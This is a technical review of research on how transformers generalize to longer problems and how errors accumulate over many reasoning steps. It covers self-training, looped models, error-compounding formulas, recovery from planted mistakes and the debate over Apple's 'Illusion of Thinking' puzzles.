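In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) increased the training lengths one step at a time without changing the architecture. They trained a transformer with 14 million parameters and no position encoding on correct sums of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they added its answers, right or wrong, to the training data. After more training, it moved on to 18 digits. After repeated cycles, it was almost perfect on 100-digit sums. With the same method, a model that had learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120.

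On harder tasks, the method failed without some way to remove wrong answers. If a model produces bad answers at one length, it learns from them, produces worse ones at the next, and soon collapses. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They used two filters that do not require knowing the correct answer:

- They discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because many wrong answers had missing digits or steps. With this filter, a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits in the usual order stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.
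- They trained several models with different random seeds and kept only answers on which most or all of them agreed. For products of five- and six-digit numbers, the average model was right 31% of the time, but the answers shared by at least four of five models were right 93.3% of the time.

Multiplication needed both filters and a scratchpad with partial products and running totals. The models started with correct examples of up to 5×5 digits. Without filters, accuracy on 6×6 problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters, the models were nearly perfect up to 9×9 after 31 rounds, and on a faster schedule they reached 10×10 in 19 rounds. Filtering by agreement among three models also extended maze solving from paths of 9 moves to paths of 30, and worked about as well as using a program to check every move.

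The models did not correct their own mistakes. Their accuracy on examples they had originally answered wrongly fell in later rounds, so they were memorizing the wrong answers. They could still improve on other problems if the errors were rare enough, and they tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

The model progressed from 16-digit to 100-digit sums by extrapolating one digit per round, so it had already trained on 99-digit sums when it faced 100-digit ones. But in copying and reversed addition, the number of lengths beyond its training data at which it exceeded 99% accuracy also rose roughly in line with the number of rounds. This would not happen if the model were only getting used to one new length at a time, so the training seems to have brought it closer to a general rule.

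The method requires someone to supply longer problems and rank them by difficulty, and the model must already be able to solve some problems slightly longer than those it was trained on. These requirements are easy to meet in arithmetic but hard to meet elsewhere, although Lee and colleagues point out that multiplication without written steps fails the second.

### Running the same layers more times

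Looped transformers, which reuse the same layers, can do more computation on harder problems without writing out intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) matches the number of loops to the size of the problem and supervises only the final answer in training. Its models outperformed the alternatives on longer problems, including copying, parity and addition. In experiments by McLeish and colleagues, looping raised the accuracy of models with Abacus embeddings from 92.9% to 99.1% on sums beyond the training range but with no more than 100 digits.

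Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) object in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that Fan and colleagues' method requires knowing in advance how many steps each problem needs. They used chains of lookups, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", to study models that are not given this number. An ordinary transformer identifies the performer, John Lennon, in its early layers and must look up his spouse in its later ones. If training has stored the fact about his spouse only in the early layers, the later ones cannot use it. In a looped model, the same layers handle both lookups.

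In one experiment, the models learned 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which never appeared in a chain during training. A four-layer model that ran its layers at least twice learned to combine these facts, but only after long training in which it first memorized the examples and then generalized to familiar kinds of combination. An ordinary transformer never learned to combine them, even with the same total number of layer applications.

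Kohli and colleagues then trained looped models on chains of up to 12 lookups. A model trained with eight loops could follow chains of up to 19 lookups, but only with more loops at test time than in training. A model trained with six loops could follow up to 14. Extra loops eventually did harm, because the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the next-best answer rose to a peak and then shrank, which the researchers call overthinking. Longer chains needed more loops, but their peak was lower, so extra loops helped less on them.

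### What a fixed vocabulary allows

A transformer that writes intermediate steps can in principle solve problems far beyond TC0, the limit for a single pass. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this remains true when the model must learn the steps from short examples and continue them correctly on longer problems.

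Kraus and colleagues build on C-RASP, a relative of RASP-L whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues had proved that an idealized learner that prefers simple solutions generalizes to longer inputs on tasks C-RASP can express. Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program with standard position information can write out the steps using a fixed vocabulary, the problem is in TC0. On a problem outside TC0, the idealized learner must keep failing at some longer lengths if the test lengths outgrow the training lengths fast enough. Writing out steps extends what a transformer can compute, but on this theory it does not equally extend what the transformer can learn to do at every length.

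The difficulty is again finding the right information. To simulate a computer, the model has to look up the latest value of a particular memory cell in its own text. A fixed vocabulary cannot give every cell its own name. Even if a cell has a name, the text may contain many old values for it, and the model cannot pick out the most recent one by counting.

Kraus and colleagues avoid this problem with two changes to the format. Signposts are tokens that name each cell, and their number grows with the size of the problem. Value-change encoding records a cell's old and new values instead of just the new one. If a cell starts at 0 and the text records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, there are two changes to 1 and one to 0, so the model can work out from the counts alone that the value is now 1. With both changes, the idealized learner can extend any computation to longer inputs, and the number of written tokens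 grows only in proportion to the running time and the length of the input.

Parity has a suitable format that needs no signposts. Given 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more label than the input has ones. The last label is the answer. The model never has to find the next bit, which is the step where the scratchpads of Anil and colleagues failed.

The experiments tested these formats on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols. With the new parity format, the models generalized reliably to 60 symbols, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. For a task equivalent to tracking five cups, which probably lies outside TC0, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes extended it further. These figures come from the best three of seven runs per configuration, so a typical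 run may do worse.

The theory assumes a learner that finds the simplest solution fitting the data, and nobody has shown that ordinary training does this. The theory also requires an unlimited vocabulary, but this matters less in practice because real models have limited context windows. Kraus and colleagues calculate that half as many signposts as tokens in the window would be enough. A bigger obstacle is that someone must first describe the task as changes to named values. Addition and the list problem are both in TC0, so the theorem does not rule out a fixed vocabulary for them, but their steps still need a suitable format.

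### When a written proof makes answers worse

Models sometimes do better on longer problems without writing any steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof or disproof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They finetuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families either to write the proof before answering "true" or "false", or to answer immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

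In the paper's title, a round boule stands for broad and shallow tasks, which have many different statements of a given size but fairly short proofs. A baguette stands for narrow tasks, which may also be deep, with fewer kinds of statement but long proofs. Writing the proof generally helped on the two broad sets, especially in larger models. One of these sets had all kinds of propositional statement, and the other had only "if … then" statements. Direct answers were better on the two narrow sets. The largest gap, about 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters, was on a set about fitting pigeons into holes, which had the longest proofs.

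This does not show that the direct models could carry out the long proofs internally, because both narrow sets can be solved without them. In one set, the task is only to decide whether a given statement occurs in a list joined by "or", which a model could do by looking for a match. In the other, the task is to decide whether pigeons fit into holes when each pigeon may use only certain holes. A standard matching algorithm can do this quickly, even when a proof in the logic would be exponentially long. A direct model can use any pattern that predicts "true" or "false", but a model that must write the proof first has to write all of it.

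Models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong answers, but on deep problems they often failed to finish and so gave no answer. Part of the gap therefore comes from their failure to stop at the right point. Correct answers did not always come with valid proofs, so accuracy is a poor measure of how often the models carried out the steps correctly.

Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simpler experiment. They arranged symbols in separate chains and asked a one-layer transformer whether one symbol leads to another. On distances longer than those in training, the accuracy of direct answers fell in proportion to 1/B² as the number of chains B grew, while a model that first listed the whole chain kept its accuracy. Longer chains, however, favored direct answers. The longest chain a model could learn grew in proportion to its width if it answered directly, but only to the square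 root of its width if it listed the chain first. A model that lists the chain therefore has to be four times as wide to handle chains twice as long, because the relevant symbol becomes harder to pick out as the list grows.

In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute summary for a general audience, Tong and Çakar say that long reasoning hurts because of this dilution of information. The paper is more cautious and treats unfinished proofs as an important cause in the logic experiments. It also notes that the result may not apply to reasoning models, because those models learn which steps to write through reinforcement learning, whereas all the models in the study learned from fixed proofs.

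### Where the learned rule stops

Transformers trained on intermediate steps can learn a procedure that works on problems much longer than those seen in training. This counts against the view that they can only match pieces of computation they have seen, since a training set of 20-digit sums contains no complete 100-digit calculation. It also makes GPT-3's failure with scratchpads less informative, because the models that succeeded differed from GPT-3 mainly in how easily they could find the inputs to each step.

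Models extrapolate most reliably to longer problems when the task makes the inputs to each step easy to find, as in counting or copying strings with no repeated symbols. For addition, multiplication, parity and cup tracking, they have needed more help, such as reversed digits, column numbers, signposts or a record of changes. The designers knew the algorithm for each task and built part of it into the format. Each such repair works for only one task, and the problems given to a general-purpose model won't always come in that format.

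Even with a suitable format, fixed models have reached only about 1.2 to 6 times their training length on these tasks. Self-training extends this range, but only by adding longer problems to the training data at every round. Zhou and colleagues do not expect any trained transformer to be perfect at arbitrary lengths, because training is noisy, numerical precision is finite, and the network may only approximate the intended program. A good format can prevent accuracy from collapsing suddenly just beyond the training range, but a small chance of error remains at every step.

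## How errors add up across steps

The simplest way to estimate how small risks of error add up over a long task is to assume that every step has the same, independent chance of error. For language models, this estimate can be too low because one mistake can make others more likely, or too high because many models can detect and correct their mistakes.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose that a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It gets through two steps without an error with probability p × p, and through t steps with probability p^t. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

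H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Per-step accuracy | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to one, −ln(p) is approximately the error rate, 1 − p, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For example, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a one-step task, but it extends the horizon from about 69 steps to 138.

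They connect this with the evaluation group METR's finding that the software tasks leading models complete half the time were doubling in length every seven months. Ever smaller gains in per-step accuracy would be enough to produce such growth. However, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and the steps of a real software project differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a possible explanation.

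### Two propositions about larger problems

Dziri and colleagues extended this calculation in 2023 to argue that transformers must fail on large compositional tasks. One of their two propositions covers steps that don't depend on each other, such as the partial products in long multiplication. Let ε be the probability that the model gets one of these steps wrong. If errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. The proposition also assumes that the model combines the results perfectly. Wrong partial results can still lead to the right answer if their errors happen to cancel out, which Dziri and colleagues call a collision. If this has a probability of less than c_n, then

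P(correct) < (1 − ε)^n + c_n · (1 − (1 − ε)^n).

For multiplication, c_n shrinks quickly as the numbers get longer, so the chance of a correct answer tends to zero.

Their other proposition covers a step that the model applies again and again to its own result, as in the recurrence for the list problem. Let s_n be the probability that the value is correct after n steps. It can be correct because the previous value was correct and the model made no mistake, or because the previous value was wrong and the model still arrived at the right one. If the probability of such a recovery is at most c, then

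s_n ≤ (1 − ε) · s_(n−1) + c · (1 − s_(n−1)).

As this is repeated, the upper limit on s_n falls toward c / (c + ε), where another step would leave it unchanged. With no recovery, c is zero and the limit is (1 − ε)^n, the same as p^t.

The informal versions of both propositions mistakenly describe the probability of a wrong answer as decreasing exponentially with n, but the proofs show that the probability of a correct answer decreases exponentially.

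The conclusion depends heavily on how often the model recovers from an error. With an error rate ε of 1% per step, a recovery rate c of 0.01% limits long-run success to about 1%, while a recovery rate of 1% raises the limit to 50% and one of 90% raises it to 99%. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is much smaller than ε, because a step with many possible results will rarely produce the right one from a wrong input. Their argument covers only recovery by luck and leaves out cases where a model rereads the question, detects its mistake and goes back to correct it.

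The list problem does not fit the argument well even without such checking. To choose correctly, a model needs only the differences between neighbouring dp values, which the six-state automaton tracks. Six of the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5 usually reset the difference to 0, so a wrong difference tends to disappear after a step or two. The model can then choose correctly even though its dp values are still wrong.

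As Dziri and colleagues note, the propositions apply beyond transformers. They hold for anything that makes errors of this kind, including a person working by hand, and they do not show that ε is large. With one error in a million steps, a run of 1,000 steps would succeed 99.9% of the time.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate stays constant from step to step, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

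The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This measures per-step accuracy directly and shows whether it changes during a run. They also recorded how many runs were still free of errors.

In one test, seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. With a constant per-step accuracy of 99%, reaching that error rate would have taken 69 turns. Reaching it in 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even when smaller ones had done just as well on the first turn.

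The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined much faster when they also had to look up each number. The models had difficulty with a simple form of composition, keeping one value up to date while doing something else.

Models can keep a simpler running value accurate for more steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same Qwen3 range kept a counter that rose by one at each step, and the counter stayed accurate at lengths where the running sum had failed. Inserting blocks of extra text into the context harmed the counter far more than it harmed the processing within each step.

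### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the running-sum task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant. The longer context could cause this, but so could the mistakes it contains. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with no errors in the history, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue a pattern of errors in its history.

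Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B (each with more than 200 billion parameters), were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the software removes the reasoning for earlier turns from the context. They also noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier totals while reasoning, so the models may have avoided the faulty values instead of continuing correctly from them. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not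 eliminate self-conditioning.

Other kinds of earlier error are harder to ignore. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the contexts of 11 models, and performance on eight reasoning tasks dropped by 10 to 20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the failed ones, even when a model had successfully checked the earlier attempt. The two experiments' results may differ because a failed attempt supplies a whole line of reasoning to imitate, whereas a wrong total is a single number.

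Models also differ in how much earlier mistakes affect their accuracy on problems they normally solve. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same spatial reasoning problems with and without two wrong replies earlier in the conversation. The two accuracies were closely correlated for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73) but only weakly for GPT-4.1 (0.13). After the wrong replies, GPT-4.1 was therefore not much more likely to solve a problem it usually got right than any other.

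*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) confirms that length and earlier errors each hurt performance in long written answers. In controlled edits, the correctness of everything written so far mattered about twice as much as the correctness of the last ten items. A few correct steps may therefore not be enough to overcome the influence of an early mistake.

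Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in published descriptions of failed AI agents. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. One agent, for example, kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on people's reading of the descriptions, so they are much weaker evidence than the edited histories.

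If mistakes in the context cause more mistakes, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns in the context did help Gemma3 12B. This works because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. Asking the models to recheck their total at every turn was less useful. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner, while Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check. Majority voting over several samples at each turn helped only slightly.

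### How much a model can do in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked only for the final total. They looked for the largest number of words each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. With it, the best models of 2025 handled many more. The last column below shows the error rate each result would imply if that rate were constant and the model never corrected itself.

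| Model | Words at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The researchers ran only 20 to 50 problems per setting for these models because of the cost, so the lengths are approximate. They graded only the final total, so a model could make mistakes and correct them before answering. The implied error rates may therefore reflect how often mistakes go uncorrected rather than how often they occur.

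A single pass could in principle add a list of numbers of any length, since the task is in TC0. To check that the results did not depend on this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices and asked for their product, a task believed to lie outside TC0. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply much longer chains with it.

### Noise in attention

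The formula p^t assumes that each step fails independently, but a transformer uses the same weights at every step. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) start from this fact in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. In a task like addition, the model should attend to only a few tokens at a time, such as two digits and a carry. They propose that it also pays a little attention to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting small disturbances build up as the context grows. The model writes a wrong token once the total disturbance exceeds a threshold.

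They treat the largest disturbance in a run as an arrow with q components, where q is roughly the number of directions in which a plausible wrong token lies. Each component is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and its variance grows in proportion to c^(2α), where c is the length of the task. The model answers correctly if the arrow is shorter than the threshold, which has probability

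accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2·r·c^(2α))) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of u^(x−1)·e^(−u) from u = 0 to u = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. The parameter r measures the noise relative to the threshold. If the disturbances from different tokens were independent, α would be 1/2. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, which means the disturbances reinforce each other. They then fit only r and q to the data.

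With q = 2 the integral is easy, because γ(1, y) = 1 − e^(−y), and the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·c²)).

The table compares this for r = 0.0001 with a constant per-step accuracy of 0.9954, chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Noise formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 300 | 25% | About 10% |
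| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Under the noise formula, accuracy stays almost perfect for longer than under p^t and then drops more steeply, but on very long tasks it declines more slowly. On those tasks, y is close to zero, so e^(−u) is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, and γ(x, y) is approximately y^x / x. Since x is q/2 and y is proportional to c^(−2α), accuracy is proportional to c^(−αq).

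For very long tasks, accuracy therefore falls polynomially with length rather than exponentially. With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length cuts accuracy to a quarter. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, twice the correct value, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with the derivation here.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were:

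- reversing a list
- applying a series of linear functions, each to the result of the last
- the list problem of Dziri and colleagues
- writing out the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed algorithm
- binary addition
- multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length.

Unlike the simpler (1 − r)^length, the formula matched the results well in almost every case. But the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching between methods. When they told it which algorithm to use, the formula fitted again.

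The fitted values also show progress on the list problem. For all three models, the formula gives an accuracy of 55 to 60% at a length of 1/√r, which is about 88 numbers for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51 for DeepSeek-R1. The models of 2023 failed on lists of ten. The newer test was easier in some ways, since the prompt spelled out the algorithm and the lists contained no negative numbers. But having the algorithm in the prompt also means that the remaining errors can't be due to not knowing the procedure. For the same reason, Raju and Netrapalli offer noise, rather than failed reasoning, as a possible explanation for collapses on long puzzles.

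The good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause. The researchers did not examine attention inside any of the models. Setting α to 1/2 fitted the data about as well as setting it to 1, though it gave larger values of q. Even with α = 1, q for the series of linear functions was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On addition with the prescribed algorithm, q was 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

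An error rate that rises during the run would produce a similar plateau and drop. If the chance of a mistake at step i is k·i for some small k, the chances add up to about k·t²/2 over t steps, and the probability of success is roughly e^(−k·t²/2). Self-conditioning could cause such a rise without any build-up of noise in attention. The two accounts' predictions differ mainly on very long tasks, where accuracy is too low to measure without many samples.

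If attention to irrelevant tokens is the problem, labels that show where each digit belongs should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this with a prompt that has the model write each number as a polynomial, with the digit in place k as the coefficient of x^k. For 34 × 25, the model writes P0 = 4, P1 = 3, Q0 = 5 and Q1 = 2. It multiplies the polynomials to get the coefficients 20, 23 and 6, then carries from the lowest place upward to get 850.

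With this prompt, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Flash was right a little more than half the time rose from about 7 digits to 16, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. The labels resemble the index hints that helped small transformers add longer numbers, but here they required no training. Smaller steps could also explain part of the gain, since the polynomial prompt broke the work into single columns and carries, while the ordinary prompt asked for whole partial products, such as 9 times the entire long number.

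Raju and Netrapalli also suggest why written steps are so reliable on short tasks. Each time the model writes a token, it chooses one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, which removes any disturbance too small to change the choice. Reasoning that stays inside the network as continuous values would lose this protection.

### Recovering from a planted error

The limit c / (c + ε) depends on how often a model gets back to the right value after a mistake. Researchers can study this by planting mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school word problems and asked them to finish. In one version, they changed the result of a calculation. For example, one solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and the next step was to halve the sum. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27.

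| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 96% | 78% |

Each model attempted 100 such problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Most of the models still recovered far more often than expected by chance, which contradicts the assumption behind the 2023 proposition. A model could notice the error at any point before its answer, so the percentages are not estimates of c itself.

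Recovery was much easier when the correct value was still in the text. In another version, Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct equation in place and added that the problem's author believed the result was a different number. Average accuracy fell by only three points. Some of the planted errors were easy to spot, such as 40 − 7 = 89, and the solutions had at most ten steps.

A correct final answer does not prove that the model noticed an error in an earlier step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to an altered step. Suppose a shopper has 5 apples and buys 3, but the step is altered so that she buys 7 and has 12. A model may point out the mistake, continue with 12, or give the correct total of 8 without mentioning the mistake. In the last case, the model did not use the written step to produce its answer.

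Reasoning models recover well from errors planted in their reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. The researchers cut each chain of thought at one of five points, added a wrong step written by another model, and had the original model continue from there eight times. In most cases, the majority of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The two strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps with reasoning between them.

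Early errors did more harm than late ones, and smaller models recovered less often. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that accuracy dropped substantially when the first reasoning step was wrong.

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. After an intervention, models wrote sentences such as "Wait, that's not quite right" more often, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which removed much of the doubt but kept the content, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. But forcing the model to write "Wait" after a wrong step raised its success rate by less than one percentage point on average.

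These experiments may overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. One model wrote "Wait" even after a correct step from another model, apparently because the step looked unfamiliar. A model's own mistakes appear in its usual style, so they may be harder for it to notice. The ability to find errors also varies by task. When von Recum and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to locate the first error in a chain of reasoning, it succeeded 91% of the time in multistep arithmetic but only 64% in sorting words. GPT-4 succeeded 44% of the time in arithmetic and 35% in sorting.

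Recovering from an error also makes the reasoning longer. A single wrong step lengthened the chain of thought by an average of 9 to 32% in eight of the nine models, and by 390% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The extra text takes computation to generate and gives the model more chances to make another mistake.

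## Tests of reasoning models on long puzzles and procedures

Most puzzles, unlike a running sum, require the solver to work out which step comes next. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four such puzzles and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The Apple researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. Their paper set off a public dispute in June 2025, and critics found real faults in it. The latest version drops some of the disputed puzzles, adds two experiments and answers the main objections.

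### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers face each other across one empty space and must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

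A program checked every move. The solution did not have to be the shortest one, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size n | Where the collapse began | Fewest moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs | 11 |

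Blocks World was easier for some models. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 44.1% of the puzzles with four blocks and collapsed only at 30.

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with an ordinary version of the same model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on or off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles and collapsed at larger sizes than the ordinary models did, but both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles.

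The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then began to shorten near the size where accuracy collapsed, although most were still far below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude's reasoning often contained the correct solution early, followed by wrong alternatives. On medium puzzles, the correct solution came late, after many wrong ones. On hard puzzles, no correct solution appeared, and the model often stuck to an early mistake.

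Solution length does not explain which puzzles were hard. The same models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, yet failed at River Crossing puzzles that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

One objection was that the models failed because they reached their output limits. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens would therefore allow 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). In the abstract of the first version, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen wrote that the tests "systematically exceed"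 the output limits at the sizes where the models failed. This was wrong, since eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts in the revised comment that the collapse comes well before the limit.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also calculate a ceiling of about 13 disks and mistakenly say that it matches the reported failures. They add that the chain of thought can use another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. That still leaves plenty of room for an eight-disk solution. The objection holds for the largest puzzles in the first version of the Apple paper, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

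Lawsen's remaining argument is that models stop early to avoid a very long answer. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop for this reason. Stopping early probably explains some failures, but not wrong moves near the start of a list. The first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, in ten trials per size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks back and forth legally without finishing. Shortening the answers was therefore not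 enough, although a later experiment completed more than a million moves by using a separate model call for each move, along with voting.

The objection to River Crossing was correct. A three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules, so the first version of the Apple paper counted models as failing at impossible tasks. The latest version includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

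But that early failure may not be typical of reasoning models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, and it had little difficulty when the boat held two or four people. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the solver only has to find one pattern and repeat it. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably say that the larger boat turns River Crossing into a different kind of puzzle.

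Lawsen found a smaller problem with Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest can be much harder. The prompt printed in the latest version asks only for a sequence of moves.

### Carrying out a known algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. To move n disks, the method first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers found this surprising because following a method should take less work than discovering one.

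For the Tower of Hanoi, the result is good evidence that the models did not fail mainly because they didn't know the method. Lawsen's small test is consistent with this. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models answered with high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise accuracy figure, and writing the program does not show that a model can carry out the steps itself.

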